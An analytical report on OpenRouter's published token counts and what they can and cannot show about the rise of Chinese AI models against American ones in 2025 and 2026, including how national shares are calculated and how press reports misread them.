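# OpenRouter data on the uptake of Chinese AI models

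## What OpenRouter measures and how a country's share is calculated

OpenRouter is a US company that gives software developers a single interface to several hundred AI language models. It also publishes how many tokens each model processes. Tokens are units of text, often parts of words, that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. Since January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, journalists, investors and officials have used these figures to judge how fast Chinese models are gaining on American ones. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for US models in the week ended 22 November 2026, the Chinese models' 30th week in the lead. Both numbers cover only nine models on one platform, and their value as evidence depends on what usage OpenRouter records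 and what total reporters divide by to calculate each country's share.

### One gateway to rival models

A developer who uses OpenRouter buys credits, writes software once for its interface and names a model in each request. OpenRouter passes the request to a company that runs that model, returns the answer and deducts the cost from the credits. Switching from a US model to a Chinese one may require little more than changing the model's name in the code. Because requests for all the models go through OpenRouter, it can measure and compare the use of competing models.

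OpenRouter started in early 2023. In August 2026 it said it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 10 million developers and companies. The payments company Stripe agreed that month to buy it. Neither side disclosed a price, but *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press estimates from $7.5 billion to more than $8 billion. OpenRouter had been valued at $1.3 billion earlier in the year.

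As of December 2025, OpenRouter charged a 5.5% fee on credit purchases, with a minimum of $0.80, and added no markup to the model companies' prices. Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026) compares this to how a payments firm earns money. OpenRouter's income therefore depends on how much customers spend, so it earns far less from a trillion tokens of a cheap model than from a trillion tokens of an expensive one.

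Much of OpenRouter's traffic comes from apps that developers have built on it. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that calls came disproportionately from apps for programming and for chatting with fictional characters. In September 2026, most of the top apps listed in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* were coding agents, which are programs that read and edit software over many steps on their own.

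### From one request to a weekly ranking

For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the company that ran the model, and the number of prompt and completion tokens. Completion tokens include any reasoning the model produces before its answer. If a coding agent sends a DeepSeek model 6,000 tokens of instructions and source code and gets 400 tokens back, OpenRouter logs 6,000 prompt tokens and 400 completion tokens, or 6,400 in all. Those sizes are close to the late-2025 averages in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

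So most of a model's token total is text it read. Agents also tend to send the same material repeatedly. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), about 90% of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's volume came from cache reads, which are text the host had kept from earlier requests. These tokens cost around 0.6 US cents per million and count in the ranking like any others.

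To build the ranking, OpenRouter drops the requests that users or apps keep private, adds up the rest by day and ranks each variant of a model separately. In September 2026, for example, the ranking listed two dated versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash separately and gave the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra its own place. A count that covers only the top few places can therefore miss a company with a large total if its customers are spread over many versions.

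The size of a token also varies a little between companies, because each splits text in its own way. The totals use each company's own count, so OpenRouter warns that one provider's tokens are not directly comparable to another's.

### Assigning tokens to a country

The ranking lists models and their developers. To calculate a national total, someone has to assign each model to a country, usually that of its developer. Aubakirova and colleagues counted a model as Chinese if an organisation in China, Hong Kong or Taiwan had developed it.

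A model may run on a computer outside the country where it was developed. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and, with the right hardware, run them. Fradkin names Groq, Lambda and DeepInfra, all US companies, among the hosts that serve open models through OpenRouter. If a developer in Texas sends a request to a DeepSeek model on a server in California, the tokens still count as Chinese. A high Chinese share therefore shows that developers choose Chinese models, but not that their data went to China or that a Chinese company got paid.

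Aubakirova and colleagues inferred each customer's location from the account's billing address, because location data from the requests themselves was imprecise or anonymised. They acknowledge that this misplaces some users, since a multinational may pay for several regions from one account. They estimate that more than half of OpenRouter's use in 2025 came from outside the United States.

Some models have no known developer. AI companies occasionally test a new model on OpenRouter under a code name. Optimus Alpha, which Fradkin found in heavy use in April 2025, was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. 新浪网's *中国AI大模型调用量连续二十二周领跑* (2026) reports that an anonymous model nicknamed Space Rabbit reached the top three in the week of 21–27 September 2026. Any national total that includes such a model depends on a guess about who made it until someone identifies the developer.

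### Four denominators

A percentage for Chinese models can refer to four different totals, and reports do not always say which.

The broadest denominator is all tokens on the platform. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of that total between November 2024 and November 2025. The Chinese models' share of open-weight tokens was nearly half, because open-weight models from the rest of the world averaged 13.7% of all tokens.

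The weekly press reports count only the models at the top of the ranking. Many of them reprint sums from one Chinese newspaper, *National Business Daily* (每日经济新闻), which adds up the use of models "on the list" by country. The list leaves out a great deal of American use. *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026) gave US models 4.25 of 46.7 trillion tokens, or 9%, for 22–28 June 2026. The same article cites the research firm Exponential View, which used OpenRouter data to put Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined 33% for all of June. The periods differ, but roughly seven tenths of those three companies' use seems to have fallen outside the list.

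Finally, one can calculate the share of US companies' requests that goes to Chinese models. This share bears more directly on American dependence on Chinese technology than a worldwide figure does. Outsiders cannot check it, because the filters OpenRouter describes for its public dataset cover attributes such as subject, language and request length, but not the customer's country. The figure has to come from OpenRouter's own account records, so it has all the weaknesses of billing addresses.

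### What a top-nine count can prove

Yicai Global reported that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ended 22 November 2026. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, with a total of 111.16 trillion tokens, and the other three were American, with 19.21 trillion. Chinese models therefore had 85% of the nine models' combined 130.37 trillion tokens.

The remaining 79.63 trillion tokens, 38% of the platform's total, went to models ranked below ninth, which the count does not assign to any country. Some of those models are surely Chinese, so China's share of all tokens is at least 53% (111.16 of 210 trillion). The US share is between 9% and 47%. Chinese models therefore lead even if every unassigned token went to an American model, but the size of the lead is much less certain. The two published sums give a ratio of almost six to one, while the lowest ratio the figures allow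 is about 1.1 to one.

Yicai Global may have carried over the 210 trillion total from an earlier week. DoNews' *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席* gives the same total, with practically the same weekly rise, for 2–8 November. If the true total for the later week was above 222 trillion, China's minimum share would fall below half and the proof would fail for that week. China's share for 2–8 November was above half regardless, at 116.18 trillion tokens, or 55%.

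For 7–13 September, Yicai Global reported 61.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 21.8 trillion for US ones, out of a total of 127 trillion. It did not say that the two sums covered only part of the ranking, so they need checking before the same arithmetic can be applied. They closely match a count of the top nine models. In the list that OpenRouter published with data to 15 September, the seven Chinese models in the top nine add up to 61.1 trillion tokens, and the two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, add up to 20.8 trillion. Including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, in tenth place, would have taken the US sum above 23 trillion. The periods differ by two days, so small discrepancies are to be expected.

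On that reading, China's share for the September week is at least 48%, and 44 trillion tokens are not assigned to any country. If all of them were American, US models would lead by 65.8 trillion to 61.2 trillion. This is improbable, since about 90% of the unassigned tokens would have to be American just to produce a tie, but the published totals do not rule it out. 钛媒体's *中国大模型周调用量连续二十五周居全球首位* supplies the figures for the week of 12–18 October, when it is just as uncertain which country led.

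| Week (2026) | All tokens (trillion) | Listed Chinese models | Listed US models | China's part of the list | China's floor, all tokens | Unassigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–26 July | 58 | 33 | 2.34 | 93% | 57% | 39% |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 74% | 48% | 35% |
| 12–18 October | 164 | 79.18 | 17.36 | 82% | 48% | 41% |
| 2–8 November | 210 | 116.18 | 13.98 | 89% | 55% | 38% |
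| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 85% | 53% | 38% |

The July week shows how misleading a ratio between two partial sums can be. 东方财富网's *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026) reported that Chinese models had 14.1 times the volume of American ones. Only one US model made the list that week, and the US sum fell 68% from the week before. When a model slips from ninth place to tenth, its whole volume drops out of the national total, even if its use has hardly changed. China did lead in July, with at least 57% of all tokens, but the ratio could have been as small as 1.3 to one.

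A longer list would remove most of this uncertainty. OpenRouter's public dataset gives the 50 most used models for each day, plus one row for everything else, and labelling about fifty models by country would take an afternoon. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study at New York University, kept only models that entered the weekly top 30 at least once between August 2025 and February 2026. Those models carried about 95% of the tokens.

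### Use that never reaches OpenRouter

Even a complete count of OpenRouter's traffic would miss requests sent any other way. Companies can call OpenAI's or DeepSeek's API directly or buy access through a cloud contract, and consumers use ChatGPT and similar apps. Anyone with the hardware can also run an open-weight model privately, which *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, describes as especially common for small models.

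Nobody measures the world's total token use, so the available figures give only an upper limit on OpenRouter's share. In October 2025 Google said it was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. Yicai Global put OpenRouter's volume in late November 2025 at 7.18 trillion tokens a week, which is about 31 trillion a month. That is a little over 2% of Google's total, so OpenRouter's share of world use must have been smaller. OpenRouter's volume has since grown about 29-fold, and without a current total for everyone else, its share today could be much higher.

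OpenRouter's data omits some use of both American and Chinese models, and these omissions skew the shares in opposite directions, so no simple correction can convert a share of OpenRouter traffic into a share of global use. A great deal of American model use goes through direct contracts and consumer apps, which OpenRouter doesn't record. It also doesn't record the use of Chinese open-weight models on private systems, and it covers very little of the market inside China. Simplified Chinese made up just under 5% of its tokens in the 2025 study.

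Aubakirova and colleagues nevertheless call the platform "a representative lens on large-scale LLM usage dynamics", citing its scale and diversity. But scale does not correct for self-selection among customers. People come to OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them, while a firm that has settled on one supplier has little reason to pay a further 5.5%. The researchers are more cautious in their limitations section, where they write that the platform offers "only a partial view" and that the data exclude enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems.

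The authors also stood to benefit from the stronger wording. Three of the five worked at OpenRouter and the other two at a16z, which is an investor in the company. *Investing in OpenRouter* announces that a16z led a funding round, and OpenRouter (2026) named a16z as an existing investor when the company raised another $113 million in May 2026. These ties are a reason to discount the word "representative", though not to doubt the token counts.

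Economists with no such stake have claimed less. Fradkin says his data cover only part of the market. They exclude native apps such as ChatGPT, as well as popular tools, such as the code editor Cursor, that do not use OpenRouter or do not disclose that they do. He declines to generalise beyond the platform's typical uses. Lisk confines his conclusions to "the OpenRouter-routed market". His demand model required a figure for the whole market, which he assumed was twice the use he could observe. When he tested a multiple of 1.5 instead, the estimated fall in a product's use after a 1% price rise went from 0.78% to 1.10%. His main finding, that customers switch far more readily among open models or among proprietary ones than between the two groups, barely changed.

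## 2025: from DeepSeek-R1 to the 100 trillion token study

In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens. DeepSeek raised that share with two releases, the general-purpose model V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, in January 2025. R1 alarmed investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, argue that V3 and R1 appealed to users because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many tasks, even where other models performed better.

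Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), a tally by a small website, puts DeepSeek at 12.5% of OpenRouter's tokens over four weeks starting in April 2025. The US company Meta's Llama models had 5.6%, and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models had 2.2%.

### The study's results

The fullest account of the year is the 100 trillion token study that OpenRouter and a16z published in December 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues calculated weekly token shares from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. Chinese open-weight models rose from a low of 1.2% to nearly 30% of all tokens in some weeks, with most of the growth in the second half of 2025. The weekly share averaged about 70% for closed models from outside China, 13.0% for Chinese open-weight models and 13.7% for open-weight models from elsewhere. These averages add up to roughly 97%. The researchers do not account for the rest, which could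 be rounding or closed Chinese models.

They also added up each developer's tokens over the same 13 months:

| Developer of open models | Based in | Tokens (trillion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | China | 14.37 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 5.59 |
| Meta | US | 3.96 |
| Mistral | France | 2.92 |
| OpenAI | US | 1.65 |
| MiniMax | China | 1.26 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.18 |
| TNG Tech | Germany | 1.13 |
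| Moonshot AI | China | 0.92 |
| Google | US | 0.82 |

The totals for OpenAI and Google cover only their open-weight models. Codesota's tally confirms this for Google, whose models together processed 2.56 trillion tokens in four weeks of spring 2025, three times the table's figure for the whole period.

### From DeepSeek's dominance to a crowded field

DeepSeek accounted for most of the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues write that V3 and R1 consistently took more than half of all open-model tokens "early in the period (late 2024)". That date must be too early, since R1 was not released until January 2025. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that DeepSeek's share of monthly tokens among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter reached 75.6% in June 2025 and had fallen to 31.1% by January 2026.

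DeepSeek lost that dominance mainly to other Chinese developers. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025 and a large coding model, Qwen3 Coder, later that year. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July, and Aubakirova and colleagues link its launch to one of the jumps in open-model use. Z.ai gained users with GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6. The M2 model took MiniMax from almost no traffic to substantial traffic within one quarter, enough to put the company's total for the period above those of Z.ai and Moonshot. By late 2025 no single model had more than a quarter of open-model tokens.

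Some users also returned to DeepSeek after dropping it. In most groups of new users, the number still active falls month by month, but among those who first tried R1 in April 2025, activity rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tested alternatives and found DeepSeek a better fit, though they had data only on activity, not on why users came back.

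The field changed again right after the study ended, when Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. By January it had 27.2% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's top ten.

### Did Chinese open models overtake American ones?

The study's table and its average weekly shares seem to disagree. In the table, the five Chinese developers total 23.3 trillion tokens, while developers outside China total 10.5 trillion, of which 6.4 trillion comes from Meta, OpenAI and Google and the rest from Mistral and TNG Tech. Yet the average weekly shares of Chinese and other open models are almost equal.

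Much of the gap probably comes from OpenRouter's growth. A weekly average gives a quiet week in 2024 the same weight as a busy one in late 2025, whereas a token total gives the busy week far more. Suppose the platform processed 1 trillion tokens in one week and 7 trillion in a later one, and that Chinese models' share rose from 5% to 21% while other open models' share fell from 20% to 7.4%. The Chinese models would average 13.0% and the others 13.7%, as in the study, but the Chinese models would have processed 1.52 trillion tokens and the others only 0.72 trillion. Such growth is plausible, since Codesota's figures imply about 1.7 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025, and by late November the platform was processing more than 7 trillion.

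The table also leaves out every developer below tenth place, and many small open models come from outside China. But the missing developers can't account for the whole difference. To match the Chinese total, they would need another 12.8 trillion tokens. Each of them had less than Google's 0.82 trillion, so there would have to be at least 16, all close to Google's level, and no Chinese developers among the rest.

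The comparison with American models alone is more secure, because the 13.7% average for other countries includes Mistral and TNG Tech, which are not American. American developers outside the table would need almost 17 trillion tokens to close the gap. Chinese open models therefore clearly processed more tokens on OpenRouter than American open models over the period, and they were probably ahead by spring. In Codesota's first four weeks, Chinese developers had 1.02 trillion tokens, against 0.46 trillion for Meta, Microsoft and Nous Research combined. Google's open models are counted only within its overall total, but they would change the order only if more than two thirds of their 13-month volume fell in those four weeks.

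Lambert and Brand describe a sharper reversal: the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, while Meta's fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Their OpenRouter series covers only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means only that no Llama model was among them.

None of these comparisons includes closed models such as Claude and Gemini, which still handled most of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025.

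### Downloads tell a similar story with a different leader

Downloads of open-weight models offer a partial check on OpenRouter's figures. Most developers get these models from the hosting site Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models there for the ATOM Project, which campaigns for stronger American open models. By their count, cumulative downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had reached 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

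These totals count downloads since November 2023, so Chinese models must have overtaken American ones in monthly downloads before they did in total downloads. The Chinese total was 80 million behind in March 2025 and 23 million ahead by the start of August. In those five months, Chinese models gained about 100 million more downloads than American ones.

The exact date of the crossing is less certain than the trend. Lambert and Brand used Hugging Face figures up to 10 July 2025, with unusual spikes filtered out. They then switched to their own daily counts and did not filter the later monthly increases. The crossing happened within weeks of that switch, so the difference in filtering could have shifted the date somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 400 million downloads eight months later.

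Meinhardt and colleagues report a much narrower lead. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads and American developers had 15.8%. They also report that 63% of new modified models uploaded in September 2025 were built on Chinese ones. The 63% figure comes from the ATOM Project, so it doesn't independently confirm Lambert and Brand's results, but it measures something closer to use, since someone had to choose and adapt each model.

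China leads the US among open models in both downloads and OpenRouter tokens, but the top Chinese developer is Qwen by downloads and DeepSeek by tokens. Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, most of the Chinese total, while DeepSeek had reached only 128 million in January. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models processed more than two and a half times as many tokens as Qwen's during the study period. Model size explains much of this difference. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which people can run on modest hardware and which automated software tests may download repeatedly. DeepSeek's main models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so most developers pay a company to run them. That company may download the model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

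Lambert and Brand also tried to correct for model size by dividing each model's downloads by those of the tenth-placed model in its size class at the same number of days after release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. American developers could still release a very popular open model, even though Chinese developers were far ahead in total.

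### Stories and code

Aubakirova and colleagues also examined what people used the models for by automatically labelling a small sample of prompts from May 2025 onwards. Roleplay, which includes interactive fiction, games and conversations with invented characters, was the largest single category among Chinese open models, at about 33% of tokens. Programming and technology together made up 39%, which the researchers call "a combined majority" although it is less than half. Across all open models, roleplay was about 52% and programming 15–20%, so the Chinese models were used relatively more for technical work.

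The average for Chinese models combines very different uses of DeepSeek and Qwen. More than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens went to roleplay and casual chat. Tunguz, a venture investor who analysed OpenRouter's data for November 2025, puts roleplay at 80% of DeepSeek's use and programming at 5%. DeepSeek's early lead was therefore not mainly a sign that software developers had replaced American coding models. For Qwen, Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming made up 40–60% of use throughout, whereas Tunguz gives 27% for November.

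Closed models, especially Anthropic's Claude, still handled most of the programming work on OpenRouter. Among open models, Chinese ones handled the majority of coding tokens in mid-2025, helped by Qwen3 Coder. In the fourth quarter, open models from other countries, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, overtook them, but their share fell somewhat in the final weeks. Because total usage was growing, a smaller share for Chinese models did not necessarily mean fewer users.

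The study gives conflicting accounts of roleplay use. According to the main text, open models from outside China handled 43% of roleplay tokens in the latest weeks and closed models 42%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese models. A chart caption describes an even split between Chinese and other open models. The detailed category shares therefore deserve less confidence than the token totals.

### Two different figures of 30%

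In the study, Chinese open models peaked at a weekly share of about 30%. This figure is easy to confuse with the share of open models from all countries, which Aubakirova and colleagues thought had settled at an "equilibrium" of roughly 30%.

The evidence for a lasting equilibrium was weak even then. The study covered just over a year, during which the platform grew rapidly and the leading open models changed several times. Tunguz described the same history differently, with open models steady at 22–25% apart from a brief rise to 35% in mid-2025. In 2026 their share rose well above both levels. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports Mozilla data showing the share still rising through June. In a later snapshot, Tunguz found that open models had 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed.

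Journalists presented the Chinese peak as a share of global use. In *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, published on 10 December, Shah (2025) wrote that these models accounted for nearly 30% of "total global use of the technology". The study's figure applied only to OpenRouter in some weeks. Shah also gave the 13% average.

ABC.AZ (2025), an Azerbaijani news site, likewise reported that Chinese models had risen to almost 30% of global use and that Western systems kept 70% of the market. The 30% is a peak for Chinese open models, while the 70% is a 13-month average for closed models from outside China. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no share for open models from outside China, such as Llama and Mistral, even though this group averaged 13.7%.

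The headline went well beyond the data. The study could not count the use of Chinese models outside OpenRouter, so it could not give their worldwide share. At OpenRouter's size in late November 2025, 30% of its traffic would have been about 9 trillion tokens a month, less than 1% of what Google alone was processing.

Other estimates of the global share were lower, though not necessarily more accurate. TrendForce, a market research firm, cited a report by the newspaper Nikkei that Chinese companies' generative AI had about 15% of the global market in November 2025, up from around 1% a year earlier. Those figures are close enough to OpenRouter's that they may come from similar data.

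The misreading continued after the first news reports. Associated Press of Pakistan cited the study as showing that Chinese open models "now underpin" nearly 30% of total global AI usage, presenting a peak reached in some weeks of 2025 as the current level. Mozilla overgeneralized in a similar way in 2026 when it announced that open models powered "roughly a third of real-world AI usage". Shrivastava, describing Mozilla's report, gives the corresponding figure as nearly a third of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025.

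## 2026: Chinese models pass US models in tokens, and what spending shows

At the start of 2026, Chinese models processed less than half as many OpenRouter tokens as American ones. In the last week of June they processed 25 trillion, 78% more than the American models, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis that KrASIA republished as *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. Reports differ on when Chinese models moved ahead, with dates from February to June, mainly because they count different models and customers.

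### February, May or June?

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported in February that Chinese models had passed American ones for the first time. It cited *National Business Daily*'s weekly counts of 5.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 2.7 trillion for American ones. Like the newspaper's later counts, these covered only the top of the ranking.

Soon afterwards, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) described 61% as the Chinese share of total token consumption. But it is the Chinese share of tokens among only the ten most used models, 5.3 trillion out of 8.7 trillion. The same article puts the whole platform at about 12.1 trillion tokens a week, of which 5.3 trillion is 44%. Non-Chinese models in the top ten had 3.4 trillion tokens, and all models below tenth place had another 3.4 trillion. If all of those tokens had gone to American models, the US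 would have led by 6.8 trillion to 5.3 trillion, so the February count could not show which country was ahead.

OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* (2026) gives a later date, saying Chinese models passed American ones "as of early June". It is based on more than 450 trillion tokens of request logs from 1 January to 14 June. Nikkei Asia, which also used OpenRouter data, found that Chinese models had already passed American ones several times after February. Both accounts can be right if the earlier leads were brief.

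By Yicai Global's count, Chinese models had led every week for 30 weeks as of 22 November, so the run must have started in the week ended 3 May. Yicai Global uses the top-nine count, which leaves out most American use, so a lead in May is weak evidence of a lead across the platform. Early June is the better date for the start of a lasting Chinese lead, because OpenRouter can count the models that the press lists omit.

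Chinese models had a secure lead by August. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌* counted 39.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 16.57 trillion for US models among the top 20 in the week ended 9 August. The platform's total was 69 trillion, so Chinese models had at least 57% of all tokens and US models at most 43%. Within the top 20, the ratio of Chinese to US tokens was 2.4 to one, compared with 14.1 to one in a shorter list two weeks earlier.

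### From a crowded field to DeepSeek

The leading Chinese company changed several times during the year. MiniMax was first in February. *Chinese AI Models Q2 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing agency Digital Applied, lists Xiaomi with 21.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in April and puts the total for six Chinese companies above 45%. DeepSeek's share was down to 5% in February and March, but recovered to nearly 20% by early June after the company released V4. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Chinese models held the top five places for the first time, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 ahead of models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen family and Moonshot's Kimi family.

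By November DeepSeek was far ahead of the rest. The table adds up the tokens for each company's models in the top ten for the week to 6 September, from OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, and in the top nine for the week to 22 November, from Yicai Global and *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026).

| Developer | Week to 6 September (trillion tokens) | Week to 22 November (trillion tokens) |
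| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 17.6 | 80.5 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 15.4 | 12.2 |
| Tencent (Hy) | 18.7 | 10.2 |
| MiniMax | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Not listed | 4.1 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 2.4 | Not listed |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not listed | Not listed |

DeepSeek accounts for all the growth in the listed Chinese total. The combined total for the other Chinese companies fell from 41.5 trillion tokens to 30.8 trillion, though the November list has one fewer place. One model version, V4.1-Flash-1017, processed 65.1 trillion tokens in the November week, or 31% of the reported platform total.

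Companies can drop off the list quickly. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported Xiaomi in third place, with 11.5 trillion tokens in the week of 5–11 October, but six weeks later the company had no model in the top nine. Qwen may still have a sizeable total spread over many versions. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) put Qwen at 13.9% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2026, second among Chinese developers to DeepSeek at 17.6%.

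### How much US companies use Chinese models

The figure that drew the most attention in the United States was the share of their OpenRouter tokens that US companies sent to Chinese models. CNBC reported on 7 July that this share had been above 30% every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. It had averaged 11% over the previous 12 months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to the same CNBC passage, which HumanProgress quotes.

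Later in July, Bloomberg put the share at roughly 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Fortune reported a record 58% by mid-July. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 also reported 58%, and said that the share had tripled since mid-January and that Chinese models had first passed American ones in March.

The rise from 46% to 58% is probably due to when the data ended. Chinese models' tokens more than doubled across the platform between the end of May and the last week of June, and CNBC's figures may not have included all of that increase.

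The March crossing is harder to reconcile with CNBC's report. If Chinese models never had more than 46% of US companies' tokens before July, they could have led in March only if at least 8% went to models assigned to neither country. This is possible, since Park's figures for the whole platform are 46.4% for Chinese models and 35.7% for American models, which leaves about 18% for everything else.

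华尔街见闻 also writes that the Chinese share briefly reached 63% in the first week of July, even though it calls 58% a record. The 58% may be an average over several weeks, or the 63% may refer to the whole platform, where Fortune puts the Chinese share above 60%. eWeek, citing the financial site GuruFocus, reports the 63% as the share of US companies.

Reporters have mixed up the two measures elsewhere. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* presents CNBC's figures as shares of all OpenRouter traffic. Park's platform-wide 46.4% is nearly identical to CNBC's 46% peak for US companies, but the two figures cover different customers. In a passage citing CNBC, Chu gives a Chinese share of 6–13% for February. That range cannot cover the same customers as CNBC's 30% minimum.

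None of these accounts explains how OpenRouter identifies a US company or whether a freelancer with a US credit card counts as one. If OpenRouter went by billing address, as in its 2025 study, the count would miss a US multinational that pays through an Irish subsidiary.

The share is also weighted by tokens, so 58% does not mean that 58% of US companies use Chinese models. A few companies running large automated workloads could account for much of it.

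### Why the share rose

Price is the most obvious cause. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter's data team told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60–90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI (许, 2026, *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*). The gap can be much larger. In June, the cheapest host of DeepSeek V4 Flash on OpenRouter charged $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30.

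But American companies also sold cheap models. In an April price comparison by the software developer Willison, GPT-5.4 Nano cost $0.20 for input and $1.25 for output, while V4 Flash cost $0.14 and $0.28. DeepSeek's advantage was that its cheap model could do difficult work. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that the version released on 31 July came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of complex coding.

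Customers also moved to an American model when the price was low enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose to fifth place in early August, which DoNews attributes to its low price, and by 6 September it was second with 12.9 trillion tokens. DeepSeek raised its API prices significantly in mid-August, according to an analyst quoted by Chu, but its volume still grew.

Agents magnified the effect on token counts when customers switched models. OpenRouter found that agentic work uses about 15 times as many tokens per request as ordinary human use. At that ratio, if customers send 90 ordinary requests to American models and 10 agent requests to a Chinese one, the Chinese model gets 10% of the requests but 62.5% of the tokens. A company that moves one busy agent to another model can therefore change the ranking more than thousands of people who change chatbots.

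In OpenRouter's logs, agents overtook human users in total tokens around 1 February 2026. DeepSeek's share fell at first because developers did not yet use its models much for agentic work. It recovered after V4 came out on 24 April, and within about a month V4 Flash handled 70% of DeepSeek's agentic tokens. Human users mostly stayed with the older V3.2. V4 also came out just before the run of Chinese leads that Yicai Global reported, which began in the week of 27 April to 3 May.

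Similar jumps followed the releases of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in mid-June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in mid-July. Tunguz observes that each cluster of new models brings a surge of testing, after which token volume settles at a higher level than before.

Nikkei Asia also links the June surge to US export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend its newest models on 12 June and made customers worry about losing access to others. The controls may have sped up the change, but they cannot have started it, because US companies had been sending over 30% of their tokens to Chinese models since February.

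### Free and anonymous models

Free access inflated some of the figures, especially in February. The coding tool Kilo Code offered MiniMax M2.5 free for a week from 12 February, and another tool, Cline, ran a similar promotion. M2.5's volume rose 197% in one week, by about 1.6 trillion tokens, to 2.45 trillion. Without that increase, the Chinese models in the top ten would have had 3.7 trillion tokens against 3.4 trillion for the others, losing most of their lead. Some of the increase surely came from paying customers, so this calculation gives an upper limit on the promotions' effect.

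Removing all of Xiaomi's tokens, free and paid, sets a similar limit for that company. In April, this would have reduced the Chinese share from about 45% to 30% of the remaining tokens, enough to erase any Chinese lead. The effect was much smaller by August, when Chinese models in the top 20 still had 53% of the remaining platform total after excluding MiMo-V2.5's 5.39 trillion tokens. In the November week, Xiaomi had no model in the top nine, so its tokens did not contribute to the published Chinese lead.

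OpenRouter ranks free variants separately, which allows a more direct test for September. Two of the top ten models in the week to 6 September were labelled free: MiniMax M3, with 5.02 trillion tokens, and the American company Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 3.64 trillion. Removing both lowers the Chinese total from 59.1 to 54.1 trillion and the American total from 16.5 to 12.9 trillion. The ratio of Chinese to American tokens rises from 3.6 to 4.2, because the free model made up a larger share of the American total. This test doesn't account for promotions that an app pays for itself, as Kilo Code did.

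Free or anonymous trials can also win customers who stay. Fortune reported that in August Z.ai confirmed it had built Ox Alpha, an anonymous model popular with developers, renamed it GLM-5.3-Flash and announced prices of $0.15 and $0.50 per million tokens. The model's volume doubled to 12.4 trillion tokens in the week to 6 September and was still 12.2 trillion in late November.

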